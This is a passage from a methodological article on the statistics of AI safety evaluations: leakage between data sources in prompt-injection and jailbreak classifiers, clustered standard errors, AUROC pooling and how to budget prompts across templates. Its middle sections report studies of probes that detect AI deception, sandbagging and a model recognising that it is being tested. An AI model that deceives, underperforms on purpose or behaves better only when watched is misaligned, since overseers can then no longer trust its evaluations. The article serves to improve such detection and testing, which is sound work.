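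When Enron is left out of the training data, most of the remaining emails are probably malicious, because two sources of attacks, BIPIA and LLMail, contain emails with hidden instructions. The classifier trained without Enron flagged 17% of Enron's harmless emails, perhaps simply because they were emails.

Fomin also left out all the sources of one kind of attack together. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, but it barely changed for jailbreaks (70.8% to 69.8%) and for injections hidden in outside data (62.3% to 61.6%). For jailbreaks and injections, then, training on other sources of the same kind of attack had made almost no difference. The attacks may have so little in common across sources that each source is a new task, or the classifier may have learned to recognise sources instead of attacks. This test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

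With AUROCs of 0.996 and 0.912, the formula used earlier for patients would imply that the classifier recognised 79% of the items. But the formula assumes that items are equally hard in both kinds of split, so it probably overstates the leakage here.

**Pooling scores from different classifiers** may also explain part of the gap. The AUROC of 0.912 combines all 105,034 scores, but a different classifier produced the scores for each source. About 98% of the pairs therefore compare scores from two classifiers, which may not use the same scale.

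An extreme example shows how this can lower the AUROC. Suppose a classifier is tested on five malicious and five benign prompts, leaving out one at a time, and it ignores the text and outputs the share of malicious prompts in its training data. When it scores a malicious prompt, four of the other nine are malicious, so the score is 0.44. When it scores a benign prompt, five of the other nine are malicious, so the score is 0.56. Every benign prompt outranks every malicious one, so the pooled AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) also found AUROCs below 0.5 with real classifiers on random data. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) calls pooling very risky for estimating the AUROC.

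The same thing could happen with whole sources, because leaving out a purely malicious source makes malicious prompts rarer in the training data. Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which should remove most of this effect, but some classifiers could still give higher scores overall than others. Suppose the AUROC would be 0.95 if one classifier produced all the scores. If the scores within each class are normally distributed and each classifier adds a random shift with half their variance, the pooled AUROC drops to 0.91. Ordinary cross-validation is much less affected because its five classifiers learn from nearly the same data.

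Averaging the within-source AUROCs would avoid pooling, but AUROC is undefined for the 11 sources with only one class. For the probe on sparse-autoencoder features, the average over the six mixed sources was 0.867 and the pooled AUROC over all sources was 0.838, with slightly different settings. Both are low, so pooling is probably not the main cause of the drop. Settling this would require the within-source AUROCs from ordinary cross-validation, which Fomin doesn't report.

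Pooling also gives more weight to sources with many prompts, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes for grouped data generally. BIPIA, one of the harder sources, supplied 29% of the malicious prompts, while HarmBench, which was harder still, supplied less than 1%.

At least one flaw works in the other direction. About 10.5% of the prompts have an exact copy in another source, and all of these are benign. Leaving out one source doesn't remove the copies in the others, so the classifier had already seen some of the benign test prompts.

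The gap is also less certain than the reported interval suggests. The 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.912 is narrow, from 0.911 to 0.915, because DeLong's method treats all the prompts as independent. The accuracies give a better idea of the uncertainty. They averaged 80.6% over the 17 left-out sources but ranged from 42.8% for HarmBench to 99.6% for Dolly, with a standard deviation of 16 points. If the 17 sources are a sample of those a classifier might be used on, the standard error of the average is about 16 / √17, or 4 points, compared with 0.1 points if the prompts are treated as independent. Results for one source can also differ completely between language models. With InjecAgent left out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, but the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

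Benign prompts may come from even fewer sources. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) used prompts from five new sources to test jailbreak filters trained on four others. All 100 benign test prompts came from one of the five new sources, so the test measured the false positive rate for only that source.

### Seven remedies that didn't close the gap

Fomin tried seven ways to make the classifier rely less on the source. The changes in accuracy on left-out sources were small, and most were negative:

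| Remedy | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the source | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts so that every source counts equally | −1.0 |
| Use a milder version of the same weights | −0.5 |
| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
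| Switch off 22 features that depend on particular sources (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify sources, which the second remedy removes, evidently carry information about attacks as well. The remedy raised detection by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

This overlap isn't surprising. If every example of an attack comes from one source, the training data can't show which features belong to the attack and which to the source, and reweighting the same prompts doesn't add that information.

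The features that depend on particular sources don't explain the gap by themselves either. On Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights lost at least half of their weight when one of the sources was left out. Removing all 14 lowered the average within-source AUROC by only 0.001, apparently because other features carried the same information. The count would be 7 with a stricter cut-off and 28 with a looser one.

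*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tested probes for detecting cyber misuse, also concludes that new types of input remain difficult. It adds that language models used as classifiers have the same weakness.

### Deception detectors on new datasets

Tests of deception detectors avoid some of these complications. Each dataset contains both honest and deceptive answers, and one classifier scores all of them, so the AUROC is calculated within a single source, without pooling.

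Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, started with a standard probe trained on simple factual statements, which the language model processes once after being told to be honest and once after being told to be deceptive. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten other datasets. It was 0.984 on a game in which the model tries to convince a user of something, and 0.518 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of abilities). On questions that put the model under pressure to lie about facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

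Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20% reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A reader who saw only these results might think the problem was nearly solved.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. They compared it with probes trained on the test datasets themselves:

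| Test dataset | AUROC, trained on role-playing | AUROC, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

Despite the drop, Yoo and Skapars found that the role-playing data were useful for detecting other kinds of deception, which suggests that the kinds are not entirely different tasks. They reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-playing data vary most, and searched for small subsets that worked well on each new dataset. A probe trained only on role-playing data and restricted to about 15 of these components reached roughly 0.93 on insider-trading reports and 0.83 on sandbagging.

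The search used labelled examples from the new datasets, so it isn't a method for unseen data. But it shows that the role-playing data contained signals that carry over, and that the ordinary probe relied too much on signals that don't. For these two datasets, most of the loss comes from what the probe learned, not from a lack of usable information.

The instructions used to create the training data seem to matter more than the number of items. Across 2,000 probes, Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. Hundreds of statements processed with one pair of instructions are therefore closer to one cluster than to hundreds of independent examples. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about probes that detect whether a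 model recognises a test. It argues that averaging over more prompts can make a flawed comparison between models reliable, but adding test items can't.

Wrong labels may also explain some of the variation between datasets. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

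### Telling tests from real use

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would in real use, so researchers train probes to detect this recognition. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether such probes detect only the format of a benchmark. The first probe learned to separate benchmark questions from everyday requests of similar length. Devbunova then had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite everyday requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of these rewritten requests as tests, but none of a set of conversational test items.

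A second probe's training data included all four types of prompt, so the format no longer predicted the label. This probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational test items. Devbunova concludes that the probe had learned the underlying concept.

That conclusion may be too generous, because the second probe's test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts. All the conversational test items came from one dataset, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the benchmark-style versions of everyday requests. The probe could have learned to recognise that dataset and DeepSeek's style.

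Another result in the paper fits this explanation. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. Even a good detector might miss many of these prompts, because they look like ordinary requests from a malicious user. But the second probe missed all of them, and it was not checked on any other new sources.

### Prompts and transcripts by the same author

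Researchers studying abusive language reported the problem of shared authors in 2019. Wiegand and colleagues showed that a few users had written most of the abusive tweets in a popular dataset, so a classifier could do well by recognising those users. Arango and colleagues found that published hate-speech classifiers did much worse when no user had tweets in both the training and test sets. Geva and colleagues reported a similar problem with test questions written by crowd workers. Models often did worse on questions by workers who had not contributed to the training data.

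Language models now write many of the prompts and transcripts in safety datasets, and one model can write thousands. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 language models could tell whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The models weren't trained on these transcripts, so a bad train-test split can't have raised the AUROCs.

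The model that generated a transcript still affected its score. In a separate experiment, six models judged real-use transcripts generated by the same six models. The generating model explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores, and all six judges rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. A collection with many real-use transcripts by Claude would therefore tend to give a higher AUROC than one with transcripts by GPT or Gemini models, even if the judges were no better at recognising tests. The effect remained when the judge rewrote up to nine of the last messages.

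In the study by Wang and colleagues, the probes accepted harmless requests once GPT-4o had paraphrased them. Authorship might also explain part of this result. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, a dataset that an earlier OpenAI model had largely written, so the paraphrases may have passed because they resembled an OpenAI model's writing.

There is little evidence that shared authors inflate the AUROC of safety classifiers. None of these recent studies compares a random split with a split by author on the same safety prompts. Many sources also have a single author or generating model, so leaving out a source also leaves out its author or model, and the results can't show which one mattered.

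Writing new prompts is one way to test a classifier on unfamiliar material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) did this with guard models, which are language models trained to filter prompts. Nemotron-Safety-8B was 64.8% accurate on published prompts and 24.1% accurate on new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. If the new prompts were just harder, we would expect both models' accuracy to fall by more similar amounts, so Nemotron probably depended more on familiar material. However, new prompts that were all written by one person test a classifier on only one new author.

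## How to design, analyse and report a safety evaluation with grouped items

If one person writes all the new prompts for a test, no formula can show how a classifier would do on prompts by someone else. If nobody records which template each prompt came from, evaluators can't compute a clustered standard error either. Much of the work of handling groups therefore comes before the analysis:

1. State which population the result describes. NIST's *New Report*, which the US standards agency released in February 2026, separates "benchmark accuracy", on the questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Safety claims usually concern new prompts, so evaluators also have to say what may be new about them: the wording, the template, the source or the author.
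2. Record the template, source, author and generating model of every item, because the later steps use them. Evaluators can always merge groups later, but they can rarely reconstruct a group that nobody recorded.
3. Search for near-duplicates. Labels won't reveal that two collections copied the same request from a third. Llewellyn and colleagues measured how tightly prompts cluster by meaning, on a scale where 0.5 indicates random scatter and 1 strong clustering. All 15 sets of prompts they examined, including three parts of HarmBench, scored between 0.61 and 0.90. Evaluators should delete copies and put near-copies in the same group.
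4. When training a classifier, split by the widest group that the claim must cross. A classifier meant for new sources has to face whole sources it has never seen, the change that lowered Fomin's AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912. Splitting by template isn't enough, because one source may supply many templates. The held-back groups should play no part in choosing the classifier's settings or threshold.
5. Fix the weighting of groups before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the weights that give the best score. Prompts can count equally, or groups can. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, uses a compromise. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts four times as much as a single task.
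6. Compute uncertainty by group, with a clustered standard error for a rate and Obuchowski's formula or the cluster bootstrap for an AUROC. To compare two models' failure rates on the same prompts, take the difference on each prompt and cluster the differences.
7. Report the number of groups alongside the number of items, and the naive result alongside the clustered one, as Mandujano Reyes recommends. The gap between them shows readers how much the grouping matters.

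### How to spend a budget of 1,000 prompts

Suppose a team can run 1,000 prompts and expects an ICC of 0.3. As in the earlier example, 20 templates of 50 prompts each give only as much information as 64 independent prompts. Adding more prompts to each template could never raise that number above 20 / 0.3, or about 67.

New templates help much more, but they cost more too. Suppose it costs $50 to write and check a template, and $1 to fill in, run and grade each prompt:

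| Design | Design effect | Effective sample size | Total cost | Cost per effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 templates, 50 prompts each | 15.7 | 64 | $2,000 | $31 |
| 100 templates, 10 prompts each | 3.7 | 270 | $6,000 | $22 |
| 500 templates, 2 prompts each | 1.3 | 769 | $26,000 | $34 |

The 500 templates give the most precise result, but the 100 templates are the best value. With *m* prompts per template, the cost per effective prompt is

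(template cost + *m* × prompt cost) × [1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC] / *m*

This is lowest when

*m* = √[(template cost / prompt cost) × (1 − ICC) / ICC]

Here that gives √(50 × 0.7 / 0.3), or about 11 prompts per template. With an ICC of 0.05 it would be about 31.

The best number of prompts per template falls to one if running a prompt costs much more than writing a template. This can happen with agents, since a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025, *HiBayES*). The formula also gives only one or two prompts per template if a language model writes the templates for almost nothing. But those templates would all have the same author, which the formula doesn't account for, so the team should spend some of the savings on templates from other authors and models.

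Varied tasks matter most when failures are rare. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, because a less varied set might omit the type of task on which the AI fails. This estimate is consistent with the rule of three, by which zero failures in 300 tasks gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/300, or 1%, on the failure rate, but the rule assumes that the tasks are independent.

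The right design depends on variances that the team doesn't yet know. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends estimating them with a small pilot. In a test on MMLU questions, a pilot of 30 questions indicated that adding questions would help most, so Messing's plan used the remaining 170 before it began to vary the wording. At large budgets, a plan that only added questions ran out of them, and its error was about twice that of Messing's plan. A plan that asked every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of Messing's plan at every budget. But a pilot with only a few templates gives a rough ICC, so it makes sense to check the design against a higher and a lower value.

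### Matching harmful and benign prompts

To test a classifier, evaluators should collect both harmful and benign prompts from every template and source, ideally in equal numbers and of similar length. For example, a template for requesting instructions "for a novel" can be used with explosives or bread as the topic. The same person or model should write both versions. If a new author writes benign counterparts for an old collection of attacks, the classifier can get the label right from differences in writing style.

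An invented dataset shows what can go wrong without matching. A classifier gives ten prompts from two templates these scores:

| | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play template | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Plain-question template | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |

The 25 pairs of a harmful and a benign prompt fall into four groups:

| Harmful prompt from | Benign prompt from | Pairs | Share ranked correctly |
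|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Role-play | 4 | 75% |
| Role-play | Plain question | 16 | 100% |
| Plain question | Role-play | 1 | 0% |
| Plain question | Plain question | 4 | 75% |

There are three reasonable ways to summarise them:

- The pooled AUROC counts every pair once, which gives 22/25, or 0.88.
- The within-template AUROC uses only the first and last rows, and averages 0.75.
- The equally weighted AUROC gives both templates the same weight in each class, so it is the plain average of the four rows, or 0.63.

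The classifier gives role-play prompts high scores whether or not they are harmful. This raises the pooled AUROC because most of the harmful prompts use the role-play template and most of the benign ones don't. With equal weights, the opposite comparison, between harmful prompts without the template and benign prompts with it, counts just as much, and the classifier gets it wrong. The pooled AUROC would also have been 0.63 if each template had supplied equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts and the four percentages had stayed the same.

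All three figures are worth reporting because the gaps between them help to locate the problem. A pooled AUROC well above the other two suggests that the template or source partly predicts the label. A within-group AUROC well above the equally weighted one suggests that scores shift from group to group, so no single threshold will work for every group.

An evaluation should also measure the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, because matched prompts don't measure how often a classifier would interrupt ordinary users. Most benign requests look nothing like an attack and may be easier to classify than matched ones.

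### Prompts that belong to two groups at once

A team might take requests from ten sources and put five from each source into each of 20 templates, which makes 1,000 prompts. Every prompt then shares a template with 49 others and a source with 99 others. Statisticians call such groups crossed. Clustering by template ignores the correlation within sources, and clustering by source ignores the correlation within templates. To allow for both, add the two variances and subtract the variance for their intersection:

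Variance = variance clustered by template + variance clustered by source − variance clustered by template-and-source combination

The subtraction is necessary because two prompts that share both a template and a source contribute to both of the first two terms.

Suppose the model fails on 5% of the prompts, with 30% of the variance in the results due to differences between templates and 10% due to differences between sources. The standard error is 2.8 percentage points when clustered by template, 2.4 by source and 1.1 by template-source combination. Combining these gives a standard error of √(2.8² + 2.4² − 1.1²), or about 3.5 points, compared with a naive standard error of 0.7.

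If every template belongs to only one source, the combinations are the same as the templates, so the first and last terms cancel and clustering by source is enough. With few groups, the formula can produce a negative variance, and the larger of the first two terms is then a safer choice. The same arithmetic works for an AUROC if evaluators run Obuchowski's formula three times.

The judge that grades the answers is another crossed group. If *M* judges each grade the answers to *N* independent prompts, and the result should also hold for other judges, then

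Variance = prompt variance / *N* + judge variance / *M* + interaction variance / (*N* × *M*)

The interaction is disagreement between judges about particular answers. More prompts reduce the first and last terms but not the middle one. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly argues that if a judge favours one system's answers in a comparison, only adding judges reduces the effect.

Messing estimated these components for AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three judge models and 141 answers. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall result, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three versions of the grading prompt, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Three judges can give only a rough estimate of how much judges differ in general. The 141 answers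 came from four models responding to 36 prompts, but the analysis treats each answer as a separate item, so it may understate the share of variance that comes from the prompts.

Adding judges doesn't remove a bias that all of them share. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. People grade a small sample of the answers, and the evaluators use the average difference between human and judge scores to correct the overall result. The sample should cover many templates, because a judge may misgrade every answer to one template in the same way.

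### Fewer than about 50 groups

Many safety evaluations have only 10 or 20 templates or sources. According to *GYROval*, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time when there are 11 to 20 clusters.

The simplest improvement is to replace the multiplier of 1.96 with one from the *t* distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. The new multiplier is 2.09 for 20 groups and 2.78 for five. This allows for some of the error in estimating the spread between groups, but it doesn't help much when one or two groups contain most of the failures.

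The cluster bootstrap does not solve this problem. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, and when evaluators resample whole templates, each template counts as one item. The warning applies most strongly to rates close to 0 or 100%. For mid-range AUROCs, Bay and colleagues found only a small shortfall in simulations with 20 families.

A hierarchical model makes better use of limited data. It estimates every group's failure rate together with the spread between groups, and it pulls each group's estimate towards the overall rate, which statisticians call partial pooling. In the beta-binomial model described earlier, where the ICC is 1 / (1 + *d*), the estimate for one template is

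(failures + *d* × overall rate) / (prompts + *d*)

With an ICC of 0.3, *d* is about 2.3. If the overall failure rate is 5%, a template that failed on both of its prompts gets an estimate of 49% instead of 100%, while one that failed on 20 of 50 prompts gets 38% instead of 40%. The first estimate moves much further because two prompts provide little evidence of a template's failure rate.

Luettgau and colleagues extend this idea to several levels, such as repeated answers within items, items within subdomains and subdomains within domains. They use Bayesian estimation, which gives a distribution of plausible values at every level. A team can then report the probability that a failure rate exceeds its safety limit, instead of treating 24.9% as a pass and 25.1% as a fail. If there are few groups, the team should report this probability under more than one set of priors.

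Hierarchical models can also fail without an obvious sign. Mandujano Reyes found that a standard R routine sometimes estimated the variance between clusters as zero in weakly clustered pass-or-fail data, so the model ignored the clusters. A hierarchical model used to compare AI models also needs a separate term for each question. On 1,497 questions in 14 subjects, the standard error of a difference was 0.0157 with a term for subject only and 0.0130 with terms for subject and question, close to the 0.0128 from a paired test.

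With very few groups, any interval depends mostly on assumptions. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and a similar minimum for groups would be sensible. Below that minimum, evaluators can list each group's result and show how the overall result changes when they leave out one group at a time. In the earlier example of 20 templates with 50 failures in 1,000 prompts, leaving out either of the two bad templates lowers the failure rate from 5% to 3.2%.

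### What evaluation software does

Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Software now makes the calculations easy, but evaluators usually have to request the clustered versions.

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can do most of the statistics needed to report a simple rate. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, evaluators can get a clustered standard error by naming a field in the items' metadata, such as the template. The confidence interval then uses either a *t* distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one, or a cluster bootstrap. For pass-or-fail scores, UK AISI recommends the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%, and Inspect can calculate it from the effective sample size. Another function reports each group separately, along with an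 overall average that weights either every item or every group equally.

The default standard error is the naive one. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for people who contribute tests, lists accuracy and this standard error as the minimum for pass-or-fail tests. For crossed groups, evaluators can run the clustered version three times, clustering by template, by source and by a field that combines them. The clustered Wilson interval can't help when a model never fails, because the results then contain no information about the design effect.

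*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a small Python library that works on a table with one row per item. One of its functions resamples whole clusters, but its tests for comparing two models treat all items as independent, even prompts from the same template. Its sample-size calculator accounts for correlation between two models' results but not between items in a cluster, so users need to multiply the sample size it gives by the design effect.

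Neither Inspect nor evalci documents an AUROC metric, so researchers who test classifiers have to write their own function or use the R code for Obuchowski's method. UK AISI's *HiBayES* package fits hierarchical models and reads Inspect's logs directly.

METR's evaluations of AI agents, for example, use about 230 tasks in roughly 80 families, each with 1 to 20 similar tasks, and each model usually attempts a task several times. To compute a confidence interval, METR resamples families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and recalculates the weights every time. The results are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. When METR compared ways of fitting the data, it also left out one family at a time to avoid leakage between similar tasks.

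Eighty families is more than the usual minimum of 50, but their tasks take people from one second to more than 20 hours. The estimate for a leading model depends mainly on the few long tasks. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7. A few optimisation tasks seem to explain most of the drop. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

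### An example of a results table

This table shows two invented evaluations. It gives the level at which the data were split, as the medical checklist CLAIM requires, and adds the clustered standard error.

| | Safety benchmark | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Population | New prompts from new templates of the same kind | Prompts from new sources |
| Items | 1,000 harmful prompts | 1,000 harmful and 1,000 matched benign prompts |
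| Groups | 100 templates, 10 prompts each | 40 sources, 10 to 240 prompts each |
| Near-duplicates removed | 37 | 112 |
| Split | None (no training) | By source |
| Weighting, fixed in advance | Every prompt equal | Every prompt equal |
| Main result | Failure rate 5.0% | Pooled AUROC 0.88 |
| Naive standard error | 0.7 points | 0.008 |
| Clustered standard error | 1.3 points | 0.020 |
| Design effect | 3.7 | About 6 |
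| 95% interval | 3.0% to 8.3% | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Groups weighted equally | 5.0% | 0.85 (0.80 to 0.90) |
| Within groups | Not applicable | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.93) |
| Range over groups | No failures in 81 templates; 8 out of 10 in the worst | AUROC from 0.58 to 0.99 |

The benchmark's interval is a Wilson interval with an effective sample size of 270, and the classifier's intervals use the *t* distribution with 39 degrees of freedom. If the developer had set a 7% limit on the failure rate, the naive interval of 3.8% to 6.5% would have suggested that the model met it, but the clustered interval does not settle whether it did. The obvious next step is to examine the template with the highest failure rate.
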